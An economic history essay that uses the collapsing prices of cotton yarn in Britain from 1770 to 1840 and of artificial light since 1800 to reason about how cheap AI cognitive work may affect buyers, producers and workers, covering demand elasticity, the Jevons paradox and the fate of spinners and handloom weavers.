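# Historic commodity price collapses and what they suggest about cheap machine cognitive work

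## What a price collapse does to buyers, producers and workers

Until recently, a firm that wanted something read, written, calculated, coded, analysed or decided had to pay for somebody's time. AI companies now sell the same kinds of work as a service, referred to here as machine cognitive work. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that its price has fallen about 13-fold a year for a given test score. Machine cognitive work is an input, something a business buys to produce something else, as a weaver buys yarn or a farmer buys fertiliser.

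Cotton yarn became cheap in Britain between 1770 and 1840. At various times, so did artificial light, American grain in European ports, nitrate fertiliser, the pulling power that farmers used to get from horses, and routine calculation. This section describes what followed for the buyers, producers and workers.

### Why prices collapse

A price can collapse because a producer finds a new way to make the same good, as happened with cotton yarn, or because chemists find a different source that serves as well. The English economist William Stanley Jevons recorded in *The Coal Question* (1865) that British soapmakers and glassmakers got their soda from seaweed ash until manufacturers learned to make it from salt with the help of cheap coal, and the price dropped sharply. Better transport can also cause a collapse, without any change in the good. Jevons describes a steam collier, a ship carrying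 coal from Newcastle to London, whose crew of 21 delivered in one year what would have taken 16 sailing ships and 144 hands. Prices can also collapse in a glut, when producers have built too much capacity, or in a slump, when buyers have run out of money.

Who loses depends largely on what caused the collapse. A new production method hurts people tied to the old one, though the trade as a whole may grow, sometimes in the same town. A synthetic substitute can end production of the natural version, often in a different country from the one that gains. Cheaper transport removes the protection that distance gave to producers near the market, even though their land and skills are no worse than before.

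A glut or a slump differs from all of these because it ends when low prices close the worst mines, demand recovers and the price climbs back. If interest is 5 per cent, a mine that earns its owner £100 a year above running costs for ever is worth £2,000. Losing the first two years of earnings reduces that value by about £186, or 9 per cent. A permanent price fall that wipes out the earnings removes all of it. In a slump the owner should borrow and wait, and a government that lends to him is probably acting sensibly. If the fall is permanent, waiting uses up savings that could have paid for a move. The first two years look much the same to the owner in either case, and a slump can also coincide with a permanent fall and disguise it.

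### Buyers, substitutes and complements

When a price collapses, existing buyers immediately pay less for what they already use, but the larger effect often comes from uses that were too expensive before. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the price of stone in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start using it instead of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Each use becomes worthwhile below a certain price, so more uses become worthwhile as the price falls.

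A price collapse also raises or lowers the value of other goods. If air fares drop, a boarding house in a seaside town loses guests because a holiday there is a substitute, something people can choose instead of flying. A hotel near a Spanish airport gains guests because it is a complement, something people use together with the flight. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) expect the same of AI, which they compare with steam power and semiconductors. They expect its use to expand fast and new applications to become viable. Routine writing would lose value as a substitute, while good data, specialised tools, oversight and the ability to build relationships would gain value as complements. A single job can contain both sorts of task. A bookkeeper may add columns, which is a substitute for the machine's work, and persuade clients to pay their bills,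 which is a complement to it.

### The arithmetic of output and jobs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by one per cent. It is close to zero for table salt, because a household would buy hardly any more if the price halved. It is higher for air travel, since the same household might take a second holiday if fares halved.

Bessen builds a small model of employment on this number. Suppose an industry's only cost is labour, and competition forces the price down to that cost. The price of a unit is then the wage divided by output per worker. The number of workers is the quantity that buyers demand divided by output per worker. Now let output per worker rise g-fold while the wage stays put, and write ε for the elasticity:

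- The price falls to 1/g of its old level.
- Output grows by a factor of g^ε.
- Buyers' total spending, price times quantity, changes by a factor of g^(ε−1).
- Employment, output divided by output per worker, also changes by a factor of g^(ε−1).

Spending and employment move together because in this model every pound that buyers spend ends up as somebody's wage. For a tenfold rise in output per worker, and so a price one-tenth of the old one, the results are:

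| Elasticity (ε) | Output, compared with before | Spending and employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

So a modest difference in how buyers respond separates an industry that loses two-thirds of its jobs from one that triples them. American cotton textiles in the nineteenth century resemble the bottom row. By Bessen's figures, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth 100-fold, which implies something over three times as many workers if home production kept pace with consumption. (Population and incomes grew as well, so cheapness alone does not account for the whole hundredfold.)

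The formula depends on assumptions that can fail. If a monopolist keeps the old price, buyers have no reason to buy more, and a tenfold gain in output per worker removes nine jobs in ten. Labour is also rarely the only cost. The steam collier needed about a seventh of the crew to deliver the same coal, but it cost five times as much as a sailing collier of equal tonnage and burned fuel on the way, so the cost of delivery will have fallen by less than the labour in it. The elasticity also changes over time. Bessen estimates that for American cotton cloth it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, as buyers came to have most of the cloth they wanted.

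A further difficulty is that buyers want an input only for what it helps make, and it may be a small part of that product's cost. Suppose flour makes up a fifth of the cost of a loaf and its price drops to a tenth. The loaf becomes only 18 per cent cheaper. If the elasticity of demand for bread is 1.5, bakers sell about 35 per cent more loaves, use 35 per cent more flour, and spend 87 per cent less on it. Spending on flour falls even though demand for bread is elastic, because the oven, the shop and the baker cost as much as before. Hasan and colleagues raise a related objection to treating AI as a plain fall in input costs, which is that a chatbot is simple for its user, but the firm behind it still has to pay for infrastructure, compliance and specialists.

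The assumption that matters most for AI is that people still do the work. In Bessen's model, technology makes each worker more productive. He excludes cases where it replaces workers completely because they have been rare. Without this assumption, the threshold changes. In the bottom row of the table, the industry needs 3.2 times as much labour as before, but if machines take more than about 68 per cent of those positions, it employs fewer people than at the start.

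*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) explores this with a simulated labour market in which AI systems compete with people for the same jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts extra jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8 it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew fast enough to take on the machines without dismissing many people. AI ended up with about a third of the work in each case. The firms are simulated, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the more of the work machines can take, the more demand has to grow for people to keep their jobs.

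The disagreement is over how much they can take. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that earlier technologies either made people more efficient or automated narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided which sums were worth doing, whereas AI systems increasingly do both. If that continues, the case Bessen found to be rare will become common.

### The Jevons paradox

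People who expect cheap AI to create work often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. Jevons worried that Britain's coal would run out. Some of his contemporaries replied that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that if a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, iron gets cheaper, and people buy more of it, until the added furnaces burn more coal than the greater efficiency saved. In Scotland, he reported, ironmasters had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, and total coal consumption had then risen tenfold. If both figures are right, iron output grew more than thirtyfold. He quotes a passage that attributes only "some part" of the growth in the iron trade to the more efficient furnaces,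 which seems right.

Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was hardly used. Jevons wrote that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". By his estimate, engineers made steam engines at least ten times as efficient between 1769 and 1859. Steam power spread to work that nobody would have paid for at the old rate of coal consumption.

In the table's terms, the paradox occurs when the elasticity is above 1. This isn't a general rule, though Jevons wrote as if it were. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), an analysis of machines that evaluate work, warns against treating the analogy as a law and lists what could keep use from growing: organisations may have little unmet demand, checking the machine's output may cost more than running it, professional rules may forbid automation, or nobody may trust the result. In an early measurement for language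 models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity just above 1 and finds limited scope for the paradox. With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise total spending by about a quarter. The long-run elasticity could well be higher, because buyers need time to find new uses.

Lower prices can increase demand for a product without increasing demand for the workers who make it. Jevons missed this when he extended his argument from coal to labour. He wrote that the sewing machine had made seamstresses more efficient, that demand for their work had grown, and that perhaps none of them had suffered. But coal gained from better furnaces because a furnace still had to burn coal. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for workers to gain in the same way: demand must respond strongly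 to price, and human skills must remain a necessary complement to the tasks that machines take over. The makers of seaweed soda did not share in the growth of the soda market. Cheap machine cognitive work may well lead the world to consume vastly more cognitive work, but it is unclear whether office workers will still be needed to produce it.

### Where the losses fall

When the price of a product falls, workers and equipment that can move to other uses do so. A labourer with ordinary skills finds other work at close to the old wage, and a lorry can carry a different load. The loss falls on specific assets, which are skills, machines, land or taxes that earn far less in any other use. A London cab driver's specific asset is his memorised map of the streets, not his driving licence, which he could use in many other jobs.

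Specific assets often earn rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Rent exists because the resource is scarce. A fall in price can cut rent by a much larger percentage. Suppose a field yields wheat worth £100, and labour, seed and other farming costs come to £60. The remaining £40 is land rent. If costs stay the same, a 30 per cent fall in the price of wheat cuts the rent to £10, a loss of three-quarters, and a 40 per cent fall eliminates it.

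Governments also hold such assets. The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies taxed sulphur heavily because it believed Italy had a monopoly. Jevons writes that British manufacturers soon learned to get sulphur from iron pyrites instead. The tax was valuable only while buyers had no other source, and its size gave them a reason to look for one.

A country as a whole can still get richer. Suppose ten craftsmen each make 100 articles a year and sell them at £10, so that each earns £1,000. The best other job open to any of them pays £600. A machine then brings the price down to £1, which just covers its costs. Buyers save £9,000 a year on the 1,000 articles they already bought, before counting any new uses. If the craftsmen all take the £600 jobs, they lose £4,000 a year between them. The buyers could compensate them in full and still be better off, but nothing in the market requires them to. If 9,000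 households share the saving, each gains £1 a year and may not notice, while each craftsman loses two-fifths of his income, or all of it if he is 55 and nobody will hire him for the £600 job.

The same gap exists within a growing industry. The factor of 3.2 in the table covers only the number of jobs, and the new jobs may be in another town, pay less or go to younger people. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) notes that automation could force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations even if it doesn't cause mass unemployment. Jevons granted that machinery throws labourers out of work "for the moment", but he did not say how long that would last.

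### Four questions and six cases

The same four questions apply to each historical case. Who bought more once the price fell, and what did they use it for? Who lost, and what did they own or know that they could not use elsewhere? How quickly did people move to other work, and was it the existing workers or their children who moved? Did governments protect the losers, compensate them, tax the winners, or do nothing?

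In all six cases, the price of an input fell sharply and stayed low, and enough evidence survives to trace both the price and what happened to the people involved. The causes differed. Yarn, light and clerical calculation became cheap because of new methods, grain mainly because of transport, and nitrate because of a synthetic substitute. Farm horses were replaced by a machine that did the same pulling.

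The six cases are far from a random sample. Historians write about price collapses that ended badly, so there is a literature on ruined weavers and abandoned nitrate towns, but mostly not on trades that adjusted quietly. Jevons mentions in passing that Britain used to import salt from the coasts of France, Spain and the Mediterranean, until cheap British salt reversed the trade. Some people on those coasts must have lost their living or changed it, but their story is not well known. Including artificial light, which had a very large price fall and no equally famous disaster, slightly reduces this bias. The cases can show how a price collapse ruins people and what made the ruin better or worse, but they can't show how likely ruin is, and the share that ended badly would be too high an estimate.

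## Cotton yarn in Britain, 1770 to 1840

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps. A spinner draws out and twists raw fibre into yarn, and a weaver crosses lengths of yarn on a loom. Before about 1770, people in Britain did both by hand, mostly at home, for merchants who supplied the material and paid by the piece. Machines took over spinning first and weaving a generation later. Between those two changes, handloom weavers had the best years in the history of their trade, because the yarn they used had become cheap.

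### The price of yarn

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person work many spindles by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, ran on water power in a factory. Samuel Crompton's mule followed about ten years later and could make very fine yarn. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton at more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, 2,000 with the first mules, 1,000 by about 1790 and 300 by about 1795. The first figure can only be for very fine yarn, because a woman spinning coarse cotton by hand produced around half a pound a day and so needed about 2,500 hours for 100 pounds. The machines therefore saved much more labour on fine yarn than on coarse.

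Yarn prices fell too. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* draws on the account books of cotton firms. The trade graded yarn by count, the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. Adjusted for the cost of living, the price of coarse 18-count yarn fell by 79 per cent, from 47d. a pound in the early 1780s to 10d. in 1825–27 (d. is the old penny, 240 to £1). The price of 40-count yarn fell by 88 per cent over the same period, and that of 100-count yarn by 93 per cent from the late 1780s. Wartime inflation hid much of the fall for coarse yarn. Without the adjustment, 18-count yarn cost 33d. in 1769 and still cost 31d. in 1800–04.

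Harley also breaks down the price of a standard piece of cotton cloth for printing. In the table below, the spinning column is the price of the yarn minus the price of the cotton in it, and the weaving column is the price of the cloth minus the price of the yarn. All figures are in shillings, adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Raw cotton | Spinning | Weaving | Price of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
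| 1782–85 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 1796–1800 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| 1811–15 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 19.5 |
| 1826–30 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

The cost of spinning dropped by three-quarters in about fifteen years. Yarn made up most of the price of the cloth woven from it (seven-eighths in the early 1780s), so the cloth became cheaper too. Historians disagree about how far cloth prices fell. Javier Cuenca Esteban put cloth prices before the industrial revolution at nearly three times their 1815 level. Harley (1998), in *Cotton Textile Prices and the Industrial Revolution*, used firms' accounts to argue that this estimate greatly exaggerates the fall, though he agrees that cloth became much cheaper relative to other goods.

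Much of the extra cloth went abroad. Acemoglu and Johnson report that cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent in 1814–16. Demand for raw cotton, a complement to the spinning machines, also grew, and the American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Enslaved people grew most of this cotton. The planters gained from owning it, and they forced many of the people they enslaved to move across the Deep South to new plantations.

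The machines' inventors and owners kept less of the gain than one might expect. Arkwright became very rich while his patent held, but Crompton died poor. Rivals copied Arkwright's machines even before the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, and Harley finds from the books of three firms that profits after the lapse were not exceptional on average. Since all three firms were successful, the industry as a whole probably did worse. By 1787 the manufacturers were asking the government for protection from Indian cloth selling 20 per cent below their lowest prices, but they didn't get it.

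### The hand spinners

Hand spinning had been the largest manufacturing job in the country. Nearly all the spinners were women and children, and most spun wool or flax, since cotton was still a small industry. Machines replaced hand spinning in cotton first and in the other fibres later.

In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider summarises his 2026 *Past & Present* article on the loss of spinning jobs. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, worked at spinning around 1770. In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. He concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

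The estimate for 1770 is a reconstruction and has changed between versions. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), put spinning at up to 20 per cent of women and children, while the published article, quoted in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), gives nearly one in six. The comparison with 1851 spans eighty years, during which the population more than doubled. It shows how far the occupation shrank, not how many women lost their work. The 7.5 per cent also includes, for example, a girl born in 1800 who never learned to spin because nobody would pay her for it.

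Britain kept no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider used descriptions of particular places. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and recorded what work there was. Frederick Eden published a survey of the poor in 1797. A royal commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes in 1832 and published the answers with its report in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent (including some of the same parishes) reported seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none.

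The parishes that replied to the commission might have been poorer than the places Young visited. To account for this, Schneider takes the places that appear in both sources and compares each with itself over time. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. In their replies to the commission, none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported that work was seasonal.

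This is good evidence that the work disappeared and that nothing of similar size replaced it in those places. It doesn't show how many women were out of work in any year or how many moved away. It also can't cleanly separate the effect of the machines from that of other changes over the sixty years. Demand for farm labour was falling in the same decades, and parishes answering a commission about the cost of poor relief may have had reason to stress how little work there was. In 1797, Eden found only a few places short of work, even though machines had already taken over most cotton spinning. He covered fewer places than Young, but his survey suggests that the worst came later, when machines reached wool and flax. The best evidence that machines were to blame is that a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning in their replies without being asked.

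Schneider presents his findings as a challenge to Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics, and others who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale job losses and long-term unemployment. Their view is the more common one. *Technology and jobs* (2022) finds little evidence of widespread unemployment from technology over the centuries, though the 127 studies it reviews all concern the period since the 1980s. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that lower costs and new industries eventually created more jobs than machines destroyed. Both claims are about national totals, and total employment in Britain did grow. Mokyr and his co-authors also wrote, in a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity. The remaining disagreement is about whether the women who would have spun found other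 work. Schneider has the better evidence on this, because women who spun at home between harvests barely appear in the records that historians normally count.

Mechanisation didn't always have this effect. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of English bootmaking, based on more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. In the study, machines eliminated 152,000 artisan jobs and 144,000 new ones appeared. Working bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it.

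Spinning created far fewer new jobs, and they were in the wrong places. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes how hand spinning had spread over most of the country, while the first mills stood beside fast rivers in places like the Peak District. Mills paid perhaps twice what hand spinning had, but they employed mostly women and children, so a farm labourer's wife could take a job there only if her husband gave up his. Mill owners had trouble finding workers, and many took orphans from the parishes instead.

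A pamphlet of about 1794, reprinted by Fordham University, describes how the loss of woollen spinning affected labourers' families. The men and boys who combed wool might find other work, it said, but wives and daughters had to work at home and had no other work apart from seasonal field work. The pamphlet called it "a mockery of misery" to tell a poor woman to set her children to work where there was no wool. Humphries and Schneider argue that families came to depend on a husband's wage well before it was enough to keep them. They trace the male-breadwinner household at least partly to the loss of women's work.

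### The weavers' golden age

Cheap yarn still had to be woven, so handloom weaving was a complement to it, and for about thirty years no machine could weave at a profit. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that Britain had 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780 and 95,000 in 1792. The number reached 240,000 in 1820, and some contemporary counts were as high as 250,000 in the early 1830s. At the height of the boom, about one British man in ten wove cotton.

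Their pay is hard to establish directly. They earned by the piece, worked as long as they chose, and usually enter the records as a "good" or an "ordinary" weaver. Allen works their income out from prices:

weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

Allen applies this to a standard printing cloth, 29 yards long, which took about 4.6 pounds of yarn. A good weaver threw the shuttle across the loom 100 times a minute but spent about a third of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65 throws a minute. Working 47.5 hours a week (Allen assumes weavers took Sunday and Monday off), he made about 61 yards, or just over two pieces. In 1800–17 a piece sold for about 300d. and its yarn cost about 189d., which left 111d. for the weaver and the manufacturer. If the yarn for each piece became a penny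 cheaper while the price of cloth and the manufacturer's share stayed the same, the weaver gained about twopence a week.

In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. From the late 1790s weavers earned much more than labourers. Allen finds that weavers' income from 1793 to 1817 was on average 93 per cent higher than it would have been at the old ratio. He calls the excess a rent on a skill that had become scarce. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer who published his memoirs in 1828, remembered families bringing home 40 to 120 shillings a week and called 1788 to 1803 "the golden age of this great trade". Almost every history of cotton quotes him, but he may well have remembered the best households rather than the typical one.

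The skill was not very scarce, however. Acemoglu and Johnson describe weaving as easy to learn and cheap to take up, and it attracted thousands of people, including many former spinners. Weavers could earn rent only while demand for cloth grew faster than the number of weavers.

### A slow machine and dear labour

As spinning got cheaper, weaving became the largest part of the cost of cloth. By Harley's figures, it rose from 12 per cent of the price in the early 1780s to 52 per cent in 1811–15. By then, replacing the weaver offered the largest potential saving.

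Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, had the idea for a power loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a more successful loom in 1802, but it averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, hardly more than half the speed of a good weaver. According to Allen, it could still compete because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and women operated it for less than a handloom weaver earned. Thomas Johnson's 1803 machine for starching the yarn beforehand also let one worker, with an assistant, mind two looms at once.

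Above all, the power loom replaced expensive workers. Allen models the costs of a mill with 100 looms and calculates how fast they had to run to undercut hand weaving. With cloth at 300d. a piece, they needed 33 passes of the shuttle a minute, just below the speed Horrocks achieved. Allen then supposes that weavers had gone on earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage. Cloth would have cost 245d. a piece, and the looms would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed they reached only around 1820. Without the weavers' golden age of high wages, somebody would have had to pay for nearly two more decades of development before power looms could undercut hand weaving.

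The close match between 33 and 35 shouldn't count for much, since the model's assumptions about depreciation and the return on capital could easily shift the result by a few passes. Allen's comparison with Ireland is more persuasive. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's linen manufacturers were still using handlooms in the 1840s, when power looms had nearly replaced hand weaving of cotton in Britain. Irish weavers' wages were low, and the manufacturers began buying power looms after famine and emigration had raised those wages in the 1850s, although technical problems also slowed adoption.

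If Allen is right, the boom in hand weaving, the complement to cheap yarn, helped bring about weaving's automation. Cheap yarn raised weavers' pay, which made even a slow power loom worth building and then improving. The improvements were permanent, and once looms ran at 76 passes a minute, as they did after Richard Roberts's patent of 1822, they could also undercut weavers on ordinary pay.

### The dispute over spinners' wages

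Allen explains the spinning machines in the same way. He argues that a growing wool industry had used up the supply of spinners by the eighteenth century. This raised their wages and made the first crude jennies and water frames worth developing in Britain when they would not have been profitable elsewhere. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have disputed this since their first paper on the subject, which used a long series of spinners' wages they compiled from archives and printed sources.

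Humphries and Schneider found that spinners were badly paid even by the standards of women's work, and that their wages showed no rise that could have prompted the inventions. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data were of little use for the question, mainly because they had mixed in part-time spinners, workhouse inmates and makers of poor yarn. He argued that a strong, hard-working young woman could spin about a pound of coarse yarn a day and earn 8d., and that actual incomes were low because most spinners worked only about 100 days a year.

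*Wages at the Wheel* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) added some 1,700 observations and raised several strong objections to Allen's account. Allen's wage series had earlier peaked at 12d. a day in the early 1770s, just when the machines appeared, and he had since dropped that figure without explaining why. His figure for a spinner's output, a pound a day, also looks too high. The paper reworks numbers from one of his own sources, an 1823 history of the cotton trade, and the result implies about half a pound. Thomas Jefferson recorded that enslaved women on his plantation, presumably under close supervision, spun 8 ounces of cotton a day. Employers also paid by the pound, so it made no difference to them whether a spinner took one day or two. They could also hold rates down together, as in Suffolk, where the masters agreed spinners' pay at an annual meeting in the wool hall.

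Humphries and Schneider have the better case on wages, because they have thousands of observations, many of them actual payments, against a handful of reports by commentators. Their evidence weakens Allen's explanation of the spinning machines. It weakens his account of the power loom much less, because cloth and yarn prices confirm that weavers were well paid. It also means that low pay did not protect spinners from mechanisation. Manufacturers had other reasons to mechanise, including tighter control over the work and more output from children.

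### The fall in weavers' pay

The figures for weavers and power looms come from Allen.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Acemoglu and Johnson trace weavers' pay using a series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. A handloom weaver earned about 240d. (£1) a week in 1806, 99d. in 1820 and 75d. in 1830. Historians describe weavers in the trade's golden age working four days a week, whereas those of the 1830s seem to have worked six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes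 and meat, and 103 pounds by 1818–25.

The table shows that weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the fall mainly to the power loom, which is hard to accept for these early years. Harley's reasons fit the dates better. High earnings had drawn in too many weavers, Napoleon's blockade and Britain's response to it cut exports, and prices fell for years after a brief boom at the end of the war. The power loom explains why pay never recovered. A weaver in 1819 could reasonably have thought he was living through another temporary slump, since the trade had recovered from one only a few years earlier.

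A handloom weaver would have had trouble leaving the trade in any case. The historian David Landes attributed the weavers' persistence to their independence and their dislike of factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is only part of the explanation, because Lancashire had little other work. Spinning was already mechanized, no other industry was booming, and cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. Power-loom weaving never needed nearly as many workers as handloom weaving had. Weavers left the trade slowly until factories of all kinds expanded in the 1820s, and more than 220,000 were still working handlooms in 1832, after a quarter of a century of falling pay.

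From 1806 to 1820, the number of cotton workers, including both factory workers and handloom weavers, rose by about a third. Average weekly pay fell from 200d. to 108d., so the industry's total wage bill fell by more than a quarter even as output grew rapidly. A count of jobs would have missed most of this. A simple calculation from the elasticity of demand assumes steady wages, so it would have predicted that the wage bill would grow with the workforce.

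### Petitions, machine breaking and poor relief

Spinners protested first. Crowds destroyed spinning machines in the 1770s, and the last serious riots were in 1779. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the small jennies belonged to the poor and the patent machines to the rich, so they objected to who owned the machines as much as to the machines themselves. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire but took no action.

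Attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this was because weaving soon absorbed the people the machines had put out of work. They also thought that economists of the time took this for a general rule. Weaving probably did absorb the displaced spinners in Lancashire. But the women who lost wool spinning in Suffolk or Gloucestershire were scattered over hundreds of villages, with no local mill to attack and no weaving work to take up, so their lack of protest is weak evidence that they were all right.

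The weavers were concentrated in a few districts and better organised, and they asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage. The House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808, and weavers around Manchester went on strike. They petitioned again in 1811 without success, and proposals in the 1830s for local boards to fix weaving rates also failed. Less than a tenth of adult men could vote before 1832, and the law banned workers from bargaining together until 1824.

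Only some of the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were weavers. The movement began among framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who worked on a type of machine that was already old and were fighting wage cuts and shoddy goods. It spread to Yorkshire, among the men who finished woollen cloth, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills in 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Power looms were still rare, so the attacks can't have delayed their spread much. The weavers stayed angry despite the repression, and their demands widened from wages to the vote. In August 1819 troops broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester and killed several, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre.

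In 1819 the economist David Ricardo entered Parliament and told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though no document proves it.

Public help came through poor relief, which each parish funded from local taxes. As spinning disappeared, relief became a substitute for women's earnings in low-wage farming counties. Humphries and Schneider report that contemporaries widely saw the loss of spinning as a cause of the soaring cost of relief. The economists who drafted the reform of 1834 believed that relief itself increased poverty. The parishes had described the lost spinning work in their answers to the commission, but the act still cut payments sharply (Clark and Page, *Welfare reform, 1834*). The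 authorities made some half-hearted attempts to move families to the factory districts, but the mills there still had few jobs for the husbands.

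## Artificial light since 1800

A pound of 40-count yarn was much the same in 1830 as in 1780, so old account books show how far its price fell. Light is harder to price because the product kept changing. In 1800 most people in Britain who lit their rooms burned tallow candles, made from animal fat. Later generations burned coal gas or kerosene, a lamp oil distilled from petroleum, and then used electric bulbs. These products can be compared by the amount of light they give. By that measure, light has become thousands of times cheaper, and most of the gain went to the people who used it.

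### Pricing the light instead of the fuel

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculated the price of light from how much fuel each kind of lamp needed to produce 1,000 lumen-hours and what that fuel cost. A lumen is a unit of light output. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt bulb about 700, so producing 1,000 lumen-hours takes the candle 77 hours and the bulb less than an hour and a half.

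By his figures, 1,000 lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and an eighth of a cent in 1992, although most other prices rose several-fold in between. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* repeats his estimate that prehistoric people worked 58 hours for this much light, mostly gathering wood, and that it still took more than five hours' work in 1800. By 1992 it took less than half a second. Part of the fall after 1800 reflects higher wages.

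An ordinary price index misses most of this because it tracks the price of what people buy, such as candles or electricity. Suppose a household uses 60-watt bulbs and pays 10p for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A thousand lumen-hours take 0.086 kilowatt-hours and cost 0.86p. The household then switches to 15-watt fluorescent bulbs, which give 800 lumens each, and the price of electricity rises to 12p. The same light now takes 0.019 kilowatt-hours and costs 0.23p. The index rises by 20 per cent while the price of light falls by 74 per cent (leaving aside the bulbs, which cost more at first), so the index is now too high by a factor of 4.6.

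The same error occurs when a household moves from candles to gas. Statisticians typically follow the price of candles up to some year and the price of gas after that, and join the two series so that the switch itself counts as no change in price. Five such errors, each by a factor of 4.6, multiply to about 2,000. Nordhaus found that conventional measures had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

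He suggested that, as a result, estimates may badly understate the growth of real wages. The effect of light alone is small, since it took only one or two per cent of the average British income in the nineteenth century. The argument holds only if many other goods also improved in ways that price indexes miss. Some clearly did, such as transport and medicine, but a loaf of bread in 1900 fed people about as well as a loaf in 1800.

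### How Britain used cheaper light

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, traced the price and use of light in Britain. Their figures are below, in 2000 prices. The last column is price multiplied by use.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 |
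| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 |

People spent seven times as much on light in 1900 as in 1800, though its price had fallen by 97 per cent. In the twentieth century the price fell even faster and spending halved. The consumption figures are reconstructions, and those for early years are rough. In *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), Fouquet and Pearson estimated that use per person had risen 6,500-fold since 1800, about half their later figure.

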